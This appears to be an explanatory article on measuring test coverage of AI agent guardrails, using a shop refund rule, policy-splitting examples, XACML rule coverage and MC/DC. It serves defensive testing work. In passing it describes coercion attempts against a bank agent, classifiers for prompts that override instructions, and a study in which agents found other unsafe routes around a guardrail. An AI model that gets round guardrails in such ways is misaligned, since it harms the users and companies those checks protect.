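# Coverage measures for constraints and specifications when testing AI agent guardrails

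## What does it mean to cover a guardrail with tests?

Test coverage measures how much of a system's required behaviour a set of tests has exercised. Programmers usually apply it to source code, dividing the number of lines that ran during testing by the total number of lines. It can also be applied to rules. If a company has written down what a piece of software must never do, its engineers can list the situations in which each rule matters, run their tests, and calculate what share of those situations the tests produced. This older idea has a new use in testing AI agents, because companies increasingly rely on explicit checks, called guardrails, to stop an agent from taking an action that breaks a rule.

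### Agents, harnesses and guardrails

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, together with the program that runs it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the model, at each step, either replies to the user in text or proposes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 1182, amount $40". The program runs the call and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply, checks it against a policy and sends it. Nobody fixes this sequence in advance, and the same agent may take different steps the next time it runs the same task. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, attempted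 calls, guardrail decisions and results.

The harness is the ordinary program code around the model. It passes the model its context, runs the tool calls, manages memory and applies the guardrails. A harness can be large. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at more than 196,000 lines.

A guardrail is a check that allows, blocks, changes or escalates an agent's input, output or proposed action. Many guardrails return only two verdicts, but *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes three (execute, ask, refuse) to distinguish asking a person from refusing outright. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a guardrail in this sense because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, it makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop the action if the model proposes it anyway. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service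 tasks, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Later models may well do better, but a company that cannot tolerate a single wrong payment still needs a mechanism that rules one out.

### Explicit rules and text classifiers

A rule-based guardrail evaluates explicit conditions. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the harness can compare the ticket's owner with the logged-in user and reject the call if they differ. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is designed for writing such rules. In the setup InfoQ (2026) describes, the model proposes a tool call and a separate policy engine accepts or rejects it, always giving the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. Cedar alone therefore cannot express a rule about earlier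 events. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents an extension that can, for example by requiring an approval earlier in the session.

A model-based guardrail instead gives text to a language model or a smaller trained classifier, which returns a label or a score. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists several, including a relevance classifier that flags off-topic questions and a safety classifier that looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions. The two kinds can also be combined. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a system in which a rule's decision can depend on a classifier's score for a suspected prompt attack. The rule compares the score with a threshold exactly, but the score is still a learned model's estimate.

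Hong and colleagues distinguish "symbolic" guardrails, which enforce explicit rules, from "neural" ones, which rely on a model's judgment. They went through the policies of a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%, enforceable by explicit rules. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks. This is encouraging, but a language model wrote the medical policy, and the study covered only agents whose tasks and tools are limited enough to list. The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented facts, some fixed procedures and matters of interpretation. One forbade the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgment. A developer could replace that requirement with a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word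 "compensation". That rule would be easy to enforce and test, but it would deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

A rule-based guardrail that depends on three yes-or-no facts has eight possible cases, and one correct result in a case settles how the rule treats that case. A text classifier has no such short list of cases. It may label two messages with the same meaning differently, so a correct label on one wording is only weak evidence about another.

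### A refund rule

For example, a support agent for an online shop might look up orders, answer questions and issue refunds. Its guardrail denies a refund if nobody verified the customer's identity earlier in the session, or if the refund is more than $200 and lacks a manager's approval. Real systems contain rules similar to both. AWS, for instance, shows an English sentence that lets a refund agent process refunds below $500, along with its translation into Cedar.

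Three conditions, each true or false, determine the decision:

- A: the amount is over $200
- M: a manager has approved the refund
- V: the customer's identity was verified earlier in the session

The rule is then

deny = (A and not M) or not V

and its truth table has eight rows.

| Row | A: over $200 | M: manager approved | V: identity verified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | allow |
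| 2 | yes | yes | no | deny |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | deny |
| 4 | yes | no | no | deny |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | allow |
| 6 | no | yes | no | deny |
| 7 | no | no | yes | allow |
| 8 | no | no | no | deny |

All eight rows of the table can occur, since a manager may approve a small refund that needed no approval. A refund of exactly $200 does not exceed the limit, so A is false for it, but the table doesn't show this. If a programmer wrote "at least $200" where the policy has "more than $200", the code would still pass a test in every row, as long as no test used exactly $200.

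### What the tests have to exercise

The specification is the full statement of what the guarded agent must and must not do. Each rule in it is a constraint. The refund policy contains two constraints, and a complete specification for the shop's agent would include others, such as the duty to pay customers the refunds they are owed.

A test creates a situation, lets the system act and compares the behaviour with what should have happened. A test suite is a collection of tests. The oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour was correct. For the refund guardrail on its own, the last column of the truth table can serve as the oracle. Choosing an oracle for a whole agent is harder. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds side by side. One compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the state that a correct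 run would leave. The other gives the trace to a second language model with a list of constraints to check, including that the customer's identity was properly verified and that refunds were no larger than what the customer paid. The database comparison gives a definite answer but can miss a skipped step, because an agent that pays the right refund to the right customer without verifying anyone leaves the same final balance as one that did everything properly. The second model can check the trace for the missing step, but its judgement can be wrong.

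An obligation is one situation that the test suite has to exercise. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on tools for this purpose, uses the same word for the items that a coverage tool ticks off. Coverage is the share of obligations that the suite has exercised:

coverage = obligations exercised ÷ all obligations

Anyone who quotes a coverage figure therefore has to name the obligations, and extracting them from a policy written in ordinary English is a separate task. For the refund rule, the simplest choice is to count each row of the truth table as an obligation, which gives a denominator of eight.

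Suppose a team writes forty tests in which a verified customer asks for a refund of less than $200 that no manager has approved. The names, products and phrasing vary. The pass rate is 100%, but every test falls in row 7, so coverage is one eighth, or 12.5%. If someone deleted the guardrail, all forty tests would still pass. The team then adds forty tests of small refunds for unverified customers. The pass rate stays at 100% and coverage doubles to 25%. A guardrail that checks identity but ignores the amount would pass all eighty tests, yet it would allow a $5,000 refund without approval.

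Testing only forbidden refunds has the opposite problem. Five tests, one for each row marked "deny", reach 62.5% coverage, but a broken guardrail that refuses every refund passes all five. So each constraint needs at least one case that the guardrail should block and one that it should allow. For the approval rule, a verified customer can ask for $350 without a manager's approval and then with it. For the identity rule, a customer can ask for $50 before verification and then after it. Only one fact changes within each pair, which makes it easier to attribute the change of outcome to the constraint under test.

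If the team requires one blocked and one allowed case per constraint, these four tests give 100% coverage. But they cover only four of the eight rows, or 50%, and can miss a plausible fault. For example, a guardrail that skips the identity check whenever a manager has approved the refund would pass all four tests. In row 2, it would wrongly pay an approved refund of more than $200 to someone whose identity nobody verified. Here, measuring coverage by row exposes the gap because it shows that row 2 is untested.

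Allowed cases also matter because a guardrail that stops harmful actions may leave an agent of little use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety property. In one study it covers, a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, rather than to wrongly blocked requests, and warn that the finding comes from a single unreplicated study. By contrast, Hong and colleagues found that task completion held steady or improved with explicit rules on their three benchmarks. One explanation they offer is that a clear rejection lets the agent retry with a permitted action. Neither result shows how other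 guardrails will behave, and tests that contain only forbidden actions could not distinguish the two outcomes.

Sample code in OpenAI's guide follows the two-sided pattern with one message for each side. The guardrail uses a model to detect customers who may be about to leave. "Hello!" should pass, and a message about possibly cancelling a subscription should trigger the check. Testing both sides is a sound start, but two messages sample very little of what customers might write.

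### Two other uses of the word

People who work on guardrails also use "coverage" to mean the kinds of harm that a guardrail can detect. Model-based guardrails often come with a list of harm categories. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), the original Llama Guard, a classifier for conversations with language models, had six, and Nemotron Safety Guard has 13 critical risk categories. A longer list may be useful, but it doesn't show how much of the guardrail has been tested. If a team had tested four of the 13 categories, its test coverage by category would be about 31%, however well the classifier performed on the other nine. Coverage can also mean that every action the agent takes must pass through the guardrail before it takes effect, which security engineers call complete mediation. From here on, coverage means the share of obligations that tests have exercised.

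### Why counting lines of code is not enough

Line coverage, the share of program lines that some test runs, is the figure that most developers know. For the refund rule it is almost empty. A programmer can write the whole rule as one line:

`return (amount > 200 and not approved) or not verified`

A single test runs that line and gives 100% line coverage, but it exercises only one of the eight rows. Branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each branching point in the program, requires slightly more. If the programmer writes the rule as a single "if" statement, one denied refund and one allowed refund give 100% branch coverage and leave six rows untested.

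Code coverage is even less informative for a learned model. The program code around a classifier may be a few lines that send the text and read back the label, and those lines run the same way for a harmless message as for a dangerous one. The underlying reason, according to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), is that the decision logic comes from training data, not a programmer. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code for every neural network in its experiment. It proposed counting neurons instead, the small units whose outputs a network combines. By that measure, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34%, and they covered at most 1.5% for the image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

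Neuron coverage has not solved the problem for language models. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) notes that almost every test activates almost every neuron to some extent, so a single activation shows little. *RACC* (2026) adds that criteria designed for small networks become impractical at the size of a large language model, and that few researchers have developed replacements. Even an exact neuron count that took little compute would not show whether the shop's tests included an attempt to get a $350 refund without approval.

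Code coverage is still useful for the harness. Xiong and colleagues measured coverage of the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that read a proposed tool call and pick the tool to run. They found that the existing tests of ten agents reached, on average, less than half of this code. Rabanser and colleagues write that traditional code coverage metrics "do not apply to LLM agents". The two positions are compatible. If no test executes a line in a guardrail, that line is untested, and its developers should want to know. But an agent's behaviour also depends on combinations of inputs, tool calls and surrounding data that no list of program lines contains. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) goes further and argues that where developers control software through written prompts, they should define coverage on the specification rather than on the code.

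Several established fields already measure how well tests cover rules, requirements or inputs. Testers of access-control policies, which define who may do what in a computer system, count the rules, and the conditions inside them, that tests have exercised. Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do, count the "if P then Q" requirements for which some test made P true, and extend the idea to requirements about the order of events. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check a system against stated properties. It includes techniques for finding requirements that hold only because the situation they govern never arose, and for checking whether a deliberately planted fault would go unnoticed. In combinatorial testing, testers count the combinations of input values, such as each payment method with each type of customer, that appear together in at least one test.

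## How is a written policy turned into things that can be counted?

Companies write policies for people to read, and the text is rarely divided into countable rules. Someone has to decide where one constraint ends and the next begins, and that decision sets the denominator of every later coverage figure. Copeland, in *The Dangers of the Requirements Coverage Metric*, warns test managers that requirements are hard to count because they are ideas rather than physical things, and because they differ in size, format and quality. He adds that coverage measures how well a team has tested a model of the product, which omits many details. For a guardrail, that model is the list of constraints extracted from the policy.

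### Splitting a refund policy

Suppose the online shop's written policy has three sentences:

> Verify the customer's identity before discussing an order or issuing a refund. Do not issue a refund of more than $200 unless a manager has approved it. Never pressure a customer to accept store credit or an exchange instead.

A tester would start by splitting the compound sentences. The opening sentence restricts two actions, since an agent could refuse to pay an unverified caller and still read out the delivery address on the order. The last sentence covers two offers, store credit and an exchange. Splitting both sentences gives five constraints.

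The tester then names the actor, the action, its object and any exception. This takes some judgment, because the policy addresses the agent throughout but the manager gives the approval. If the agent can fill in the "approved" field of its own tool call, a guardrail that reads the field checks only what the agent claims. The constraint should name the manager, and the guardrail should look up the approval in a record that the agent cannot edit.

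| Rule | The agent must not | Exception | Words to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | discuss an order | the customer has proved their identity | "discuss", "identity" |
| R2 | issue a refund | the customer has proved their identity | "identity" |
| R3 | issue a refund of more than $200 | a manager has approved that refund | "refund", "approved" |
| R4 | pressure a customer to accept store credit | none | "pressure" |
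| R5 | pressure a customer to accept an exchange | none | "pressure" |

The last column lists the words whose meaning is still undecided. Proving identity could mean typing an order number, or entering a code that the shop sends by email. "A refund" could mean one payment or the total for an order. The guardrail described earlier compares each payment with $200, so two payments of $150 on the same order would both go through without a manager. The shop may accept that, but the policy's owner should make that decision rather than leave it to the programmer who writes the check.

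Once those words are defined, the tester can write R3 so that every term refers to something the harness can look up: if the agent proposes a refund of more than $200, and the approval record contains no manager's approval for that refund, the guardrail denies the call. Finally, the tester labels each test of the rule "R3", so that anyone who later changes the $200 limit can find the tests to update.

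### The same tests, different percentages

The refund example already has four tests, two for the approval rule and two for the identity rule. They exercise R2 and R3, so they cover two of the five constraints, or 40%.

A colleague could reasonably count each sentence as one constraint, because each has a single purpose. The same four tests then cover two of the three constraints, or 67%. Coverage is 100% if we count only the two constraints that the guardrail enforces, and all these figures are correct for the constraints they include.

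The finer split is more useful here because it shows that nobody has tested whether the agent reveals order details to a stranger. But splitting rules more finely can also inflate the percentage. R4 and R5 differ only in what the agent offers, so two nearly identical conversations would raise the finer figure from 40% to 80%. A team that wants a high number could also divide a rule it has already tested, for example by payment method, and repeat the same test for each part. It is safer to settle the list of rules before writing the tests and publish it next to the percentage.

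Longer policies raise the same choices. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) split the 167-line policy of τ²-Bench's airline agent by hand into 43 requirements. They excluded sentences that only give information, such as how long a refund takes to arrive, and two remarks about what the booking software does not check. Other counts would be just as reasonable. The duty to obtain the customer's user ID appears three times, under booking, changing and cancelling, and merging them would give 41. Another entry permits cancellation in any of four circumstances: within 24 hours of booking, when the airline cancelled the flight, in business class, or when insurance covers the reason. Listing these separately would give 46. Because they are a single entry, one test with a business-class ticket would cover it and leave the other three circumstances untested. Kang and colleagues followed the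 policy's own headings and published every entry with its line number, so a reader who prefers another split can redo the count.

### Linking tests to rules

Traceability is the practice of recording which test checks which requirement. Traceability coverage is the share of requirements linked to at least one test:

traceability coverage = constraints with a linked test ÷ all constraints

The figure takes little work to produce and makes constraints with no linked test easy to spot, but one trivial test counts as much as a thorough set. For example, a team could report R3 as covered after trying only a single $5,000 refund without approval. Another team would report the same coverage after also trying refunds of exactly $200 and $200.01, a refund whose approval belongs to a different order, and a $400 refund for which the manager approved only $250.

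Microsoft's post *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a fault that this figure could easily hide. It demonstrates two of the company's open-source tools on a bank's support agent. ASSERT takes a written requirement, breaks it into categories of behaviour, and generates test conversations. It runs these against the live agent and records traces, which a judge then assesses. The Agent Control Specification (ACS) handles enforcement by letting developers attach explicit rules or classifiers to the agent's actions.

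The bank required the agent to have verified authorization before reading or changing the data of any entity in a sensitive risk tier. The agent had a correct, tested check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records were added later and never called it. A team with one requirement and one linked test would report 100% traceability coverage. If the team counted each of the four kinds of record as a separate case, the same test would give 25% coverage.

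Microsoft measured violations of the requirement at 8% on 72 generated prompts. A more defensive prompt reduced this to 6%, and an explicit rule that reads the risk tier of any record reduced it to zero. The company ran this demonstration itself on synthetic cases, and the post says the results illustrate a way of working, not how common such faults are. The gap between 8% and 6% amounts to one or two conversations, so the comparison shows little about prompts in general. The more useful result is that varying the kind of record exposed three services that the existing check never reached.

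### Rules that nobody wrote down

Splitting a policy into constraints cannot recover a rule that the policy omits. The shop's three-sentence policy doesn't require the agent to pay refunds that the shop owes, so an agent that always found an excuse to refuse could satisfy all five constraints. The policy also doesn't forbid refunding the same order twice. A test suite could reach 100% coverage of R1 to R5 without including a test for either failure.

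Some published test sets for agents have no written rules to count. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% gave no requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" with no definition of the word. A developer can report a pass rate on such a benchmark but cannot calculate constraint coverage, because there is no total number of rules to divide by. The few benchmarks with checkable rules all concerned agents for a particular domain, such as airline bookings. Under a typical airline rule, the agent cannot help if the customer has already flown part of the trip.

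### Generating the list with a language model

Extracting constraints by hand is slow, and several groups now use language models to do it. Kang and colleagues used one to turn the airline policy into a 48-item checklist. They built it for a guardrail in which a second model reads the conversation and checks each proposed change to a booking, but a tester could also use it as a list of obligations. When they compared the checklist by hand with their 43 requirements, they found 34 stated exactly and eight stated partially. The one missing requirement forbids changing the cabin class after the customer has flown any part of the trip.

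A suite that covered all 48 items could therefore reach 100% coverage without testing that rule. The checklist also gave one free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of four, so a test built from it would mark a correct agent as wrong. Two of its items had no basis in the policy. One required the agent to check that the reservation belongs to the customer. The audit was right to flag this item, but an airline may well want that check. A tester who finds an item like this should ask the policy's owner about it before adding it to the denominator.

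A formal rule can also be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. In their review, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of the translations, 96.1% were valid in that language, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. The best fine-tuned model preserved the meaning in 34.2% of its translations. GPT-4o is an old model and the benchmark tested planning problems, so these percentages may not carry over to current models or to company policies such as refund rules. The reviewers also give this evidence their lowest certainty rating. Even so, a team has to check what a generated rule means as well as whether it runs.

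*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing applications in which several agents cooperate, starts from the program instead of a policy document. A language model reads the application's code and prompts and writes a specification with four components: how the agents depend on one another, when the system should stop, what task each agent has, and how it should use its tools. FLARE uses the same material to list the behaviours that its tests should reach, which gives a denominator for coverage.

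Two of the researchers independently checked the specifications for all 64 components from 16 applications, and a third settled their disagreements. They found three discrepancies, all involving settings with ambiguous meanings in AutoGen, the framework behind the applications. The two reviewers' ratings agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

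That makes 61 of 64 components correct, or 95%, while the airline checklist stated 79% of requirements exactly. It is misleading to compare these percentages, because one FLARE component may hold several tasks or tool rules, while Kang and colleagues graded single requirements. A review can also miss gaps in the source material. If an application's developers never wrote a refund limit into its code or prompts, a specification extracted from those sources will probably lack the limit, and a reviewer who checks the specification against them will find nothing wrong.

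### Starting from rules that are already checkable

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, avoid much of the translation problem by beginning with templates. One template says that each operation must not exceed a limit, and comes with a small program that compares the two numbers. The system fills in a money-transfer tool, its amount field and a limit of $500, which produces both an English rule and its check. The templates fall into ten families:

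- time windows
- backdating
- amount limits
- access to one's own records
- restricted tables
- protected identifiers
- data residency
- fields that the agent may not fill in
- flags that it may not set
- dual approval

For each policy, the system prepares "seeds", which are structured descriptions of a call that would either break one selected rule or comply with all the rules that apply. It started with 6,603 seed-policy pairs across 698 simulated software environments and removed those that could not produce a suitable call. Of the 5,655 that remained, 2,863 were meant to produce a violation and 2,792 a compliant call. Every violating test case uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guardrail cannot pass just by recognising forbidden tools.

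A model turns each seed into a customer-style request, and an agent that has not seen the policy proposes a tool call. Shang and colleagues label the call the agent actually proposes, because a request designed to cause a violation may lead to a harmless one. For the final tests, they kept only cases where the checking program reached a definite verdict and a human reviewer approved the label assigned by a language model. In a later blind review of 100 test episodes, a reviewer agreed with the existing label in 98.

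The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes from the denominator any situation the program could not classify. Strict automatic checks cut 2,160 candidate test episodes to 1,517, and human review and balancing left 1,374. In the separate pool of 3,311 training records, the program could not classify 275 cases, and its result differed from the language model's label in another 191.

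The templates also limit which rules can appear, because they cover only violations that a single tool call can reveal. Shang and colleagues describe the policies as synthetic. Of the shop's constraints, R3 fits the templates well but not perfectly, and R4 and R5 do not fit at all. For R3, the dual-approval template checks that an approval field contains a value, but does not establish that a second person approved anything. A policy owner who reads "dual approval" in a coverage report could easily assume that it does.

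### How much of a policy a rule language can express

Dantas and colleagues give a name to this kind of limit. Representational coverage is the share of a deployment's safety properties that its specification language, the notation in which developers write the guardrail's rules, can express:

representational coverage = properties the language can express ÷ all safety properties of the deployment

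Suppose rules in the shop's language can refer to a proposed tool call and stored facts about the session. The language can then express R2 and R3, two of the five rules, so coverage is 40%. R1 concerns what the agent writes to the customer, so no rule about refund calls can express it. The shop could approximate R1 by blocking the order-lookup tool until the customer has proved their identity, which would raise coverage to 60%. The language still could not express R4 or R5.

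Kang and colleagues recorded what information each of the 43 requirements in the airline catalogue needs. A guardrail can check 14 of them (33%) from the proposed call alone. Another ten also need the result of an earlier lookup, such as whether the ticket is basic economy. A language with access to both the call and the lookup results would cover 24 (56%). The other 19 depend on the conversation, for example, on whether the customer said yes after seeing the full booking details. Some of these labels are debatable, and reclassifying three borderline entries would raise the 33% to 40%.

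Hong and colleagues measured something similar and estimated that explicit rules can enforce 74% of requirements. Their figure is higher than the airline count but doesn't contradict it, because they considered six kinds of mechanism and pooled the policies of three different agents.

Dantas and colleagues propose reporting representational coverage alongside the safe success rate and the delay the guardrail adds. A company would set a minimum coverage and a maximum delay, then choose the system with the highest safe success rate. They found no study that reported all three measures consistently enough to try this.

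Representational coverage measures the share of a shop's rules that a language can express, so it can reach 100% before anyone has run a test. It also has the same denominator problem as every other measure here. If the shop deleted R4 and R5 from its policy, coverage would rise from 60% to 100% without any change to the guardrail.

### Rules that resist formalisation

A rule like "Do not pressure the customer" can't be checked by looking up a field, and searching for telltale phrases would be as crude as the keyword rule for compensation. Kang and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier system that used hand-picked keyword lists for the conversational parts of the airline policy.

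A rubric is often a better option. It lists signs that a person or a model checks for when judging a conversation. For R4, the shop might decide that the agent applies pressure if it offers store credit again after the customer has declined, calls a refund unavailable when the customer is entitled to one, or invents a deadline. Each sign can then give two obligations, one for a conversation that could lead the agent to behave this way and one for a similar conversation where the behaviour is fine, such as one where the customer brings up store credit again. The three signs together give six cases to count.

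Covering all six would still leave part of the original rule untested. An agent that writes "our small team would really appreciate it if you kept the credit" shows none of the three signs, and people may disagree about whether it is applying pressure. The judge can also misread a conversation that the rubric does cover. The shop can estimate how often this happens by having two people label the same sample of conversations and comparing their labels with the judge's. If the two people often disagree with each other, the rubric needs rewriting first. Shang and colleagues report 98% agreement for rules about amounts, dates and record owners, but agreement about "pressure" would probably be lower.

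A classifier can apply such a judgement while the agent is running. Microsoft's second demonstration tested attempts to coerce the bank's agent by claiming unverified authority. No field in these requests distinguished them from legitimate ones. On 120 new synthetic cases, a hardened prompt and an ACS classifier each reduced observed violations to zero. The agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the hardened prompt and 27% with the classifier. The unmodified agent also mishandled 27%, which is still a high rate for a bank to accept.

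Access to the conversation matters a great deal for rules of this kind. With Kang and colleagues' guardrail, which reads the whole dialogue, three different agents correctly refused all 24 forbidden airline requests in each of four trials. In a version without the checklist, the researchers hid the dialogue from the guardrail and changed nothing else. The success rate on tasks that required a legitimate booking change fell from 26% to zero over 104 runs, because the guardrail had no way to check whether the customer had agreed to anything.

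A learned guardrail still makes mistakes when it reads more context. Shang and colleagues trained one for ten rounds on their generated cases, and it still let a violating call through in about 8% of the episodes that contained one and blocked something in about 7% of the harmless episodes, even though the rules could be checked exactly. The shop would do better to enforce R2 and R3 in code and keep the classifier for R4 and R5, which have no exact check.

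## Has every rule, and every condition in it, been shown to matter?

A guardrail can contain a rule that has never changed a test result, perhaps because no test met the rule's conditions or because another rule would have produced the same result. People who test access-control software have studied this problem for two decades. Their policy engines check requests, such as a nurse asking to read a patient's record, much as a rule-based guardrail checks a proposed tool call, so most of their coverage measures also apply to guardrails.

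### Counting the rules in a policy

Much of this research uses XACML, a standard language for access-control policies. An XACML policy groups rules, each with a target, a condition and an effect. The target selects the requests the rule concerns, the condition narrows them further, and the effect is "permit" or "deny". For R3, the shop's approval rule, the target would be refund calls, the condition would be "over $200 and not approved by a manager", and the effect would be "deny". Here, "rule condition" means the whole XACML condition, and "condition" alone means a single part of it, such as "over $200".

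In 2006, Martin, Xie and Yu, in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, proposed three measures:

- policy coverage, the share of policies that apply to at least one test request
- rule coverage, the share of rules whose target matches at least one test request
- condition coverage, which counts the true and false outcomes of each rule condition separately

condition coverage = (rule conditions seen true + rule conditions seen false) ÷ (2 × all rule conditions)

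Suppose the shop writes one policy for its refund tool, with the identity rule R2, the approval rule R3 and a default rule that permits everything else. The forty tests described earlier, in which a verified customer asks for a small refund, match the policy and the targets of all three rules. Policy coverage and rule coverage are both 100%. But the conditions of R2 and R3 are false in every test, so condition coverage is 50%.

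Martin and colleagues found that, in a published set of XACML test cases, 172 of 234 policies had full policy and rule coverage but only 50% condition coverage, often because a policy with a single rule received a single request. They also found that the 11 test requests for a conference's paper-reviewing system reached 11 of its 15 rules. One of the four untested rules allowed the programme chair to read papers.

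*Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and Shen, 2018) uses a stricter definition, under which a test covers a rule only if the rule takes effect. By this definition, the shop's forty tests cover only the default rule, which is one of three, so rule coverage is 33% instead of the 100% given by the 2006 definition. A team that reports rule coverage should therefore say which definition it used.

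It also matters to test near misses, meaning requests that fall under a policy but outside a given rule. *On-line tracing of XACML-based policy coverage criteria* (Lonetti and Marchetti, 2018) adds an obligation to test each rule with such a request, which makes the rule's target false. If the shop kept R1 and R3 in one policy, an order lookup would meet this obligation for R3 and confirm that a rule about refunds doesn't block lookups. The paper's monitor marks these obligations as met while the policy engine processes each test.

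### When a lookup fails

A policy engine can also fail to evaluate a rule, for example because the request lacks a value that the rule needs. Xu and colleagues therefore define decision coverage with three outcomes. For each target and each rule condition, one test must make it true, another must make it false, and a third must cause an error.

The error case is easy to forget in a guardrail. Suppose the shop's engine permits any refund that no rule denies, and the identity service times out. R2 then returns an error instead of a denial, so the engine pays the refund. Testing all eight rows of the truth table would not reveal this, because the table only covers cases where every lookup returns an answer.

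### When two rules apply to the same request

Suppose a colleague adds a rule, P1, that permits refunds of up to $500 to verified customers. They put it at the top of the policy, and the engine follows the first rule that applies. The team then runs four tests:

| Test | Rule that takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50, verified | P1 | allow |
| $50, not verified | R2 | deny |
| $5,000, verified, no approval | R3 | deny |
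| $5,000, verified, approved | default | allow |

Every rule takes effect once and every result is correct, so rule coverage is 100% even by the stricter definition. But the guardrail now allows a $350 refund that no manager approved, because P1 permits it before the engine reaches R3.

Rule-pair coverage, as Xu and colleagues define it, would reveal the gap. It requires a test that satisfies both rules at once for each pair of non-default rules in a policy, where that is possible. For P1 and R3, the test must be an unapproved refund of more than $200 and at most $500 to a verified customer, which is where the policy is wrong. R2 and R3 also form a pair, since an unverified customer can ask for a large refund. P1 and R2 can never apply together, so that pair isn't counted. The four tests cover neither of the other two pairs, so rule-pair coverage is 0%.

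A narrower version counts only pairs in which one rule permits and the other denies, because only those pairs can conflict. If the engine uses "deny overrides", any denial wins, and the $350 refund would fail as intended. If it uses "permit overrides", any permission wins. A sample policy in *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) permits access to off-campus deputies and denies it to off-campus part-time staff. An off-campus part-time deputy satisfies both rules, and the engine lets them in because the policy uses "permit overrides". Separate tests of a full-time deputy and a part-time clerk would pass under either setting.

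The number of pairs of rules grows quickly, from three for three rules to 105 for fifteen, but the rules in many pairs cannot apply together. In four of the seven case studies in the 2018 paper, with between 64 and 1,280 rules each, no two rules could apply together.

Precedence can also make a rule unreachable. If P1 had no upper limit, it would permit every refund to a verified customer, R2 would deny all the others, and R3 could never take effect. Martin and colleagues suggest removing parts of a policy that no request can reach, as a programmer would remove dead code. Here, removing R3 would leave P1's missing limit uncorrected. The team should first ask why the rule is unreachable, and in this case fix P1.

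### Conditions inside a rule

Rule coverage counts a rule as covered after it has taken effect once, no matter which of its conditions caused it to. Software engineers have a series of stricter measures, which *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out for aviation software. The table below applies them to the original refund rule, deny = (A and not M) or not V, where A means the amount is over $200, M means a manager approved the refund, and V means the customer is verified.

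| Measure | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | every statement | 1 |
| Decision coverage | both outcomes of the decision | 2 |
| Condition coverage | each condition both true and false | 2 |
| Condition/decision coverage | both of the above | 2 |
| MC/DC | each condition changing the decision by itself | 4 |
| Multiple-condition coverage | every combination of conditions | 8 |

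A three-digit code for each case gives the values of A, M and V in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, 101 means a large, unapproved refund to a verified customer.

Tests can reach 100% condition coverage without detecting a guardrail that refuses every refund. The cases 101 and 010 make each condition true once and false once, but the guardrail should deny both.

Condition/decision coverage rules out that pair by requiring both outcomes. The cases 100 (deny) and 011 (allow) satisfy it, but all three conditions change together, so a guardrail that checked only the amount, only the approval, or only the customer's identity would pass both tests.

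### Modified condition/decision coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap by requiring evidence about each condition separately. It has four requirements:

- the tests use every entry and exit point of the program
- every decision takes every possible outcome
- every condition takes every possible outcome
- each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision

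The last requirement is the most important. Its original form, called "unique-cause", calls for two tests that differ in only one condition and produce different decisions. Since nothing else changed, that condition must be responsible for the different decisions.

MC/DC comes from aviation. RTCA, a standards body, published DO-178B in 1992, and it became the main way for developers to get aircraft software approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The standard required more coverage where a failure would do more harm. Level C software needed statement coverage, level B also needed decision coverage, and level A, where a fault could be catastrophic, needed MC/DC as well. According to NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, developers of the agency's safety-critical software must also achieve MC/DC or request a waiver.

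In this setting, engineers write tests from the requirements, then use MC/DC to check how thoroughly they exercised the code. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing tests from the code, because testers then tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result. Likewise, if a programmer left R2 out of a guardrail by mistake, tests based on the finished code would not test for an identity check either, and they could still reach 100% MC/DC coverage.

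### Deriving the tests for the refund rule

To find the tests for one condition, set the other conditions so that they cannot hide its effect.

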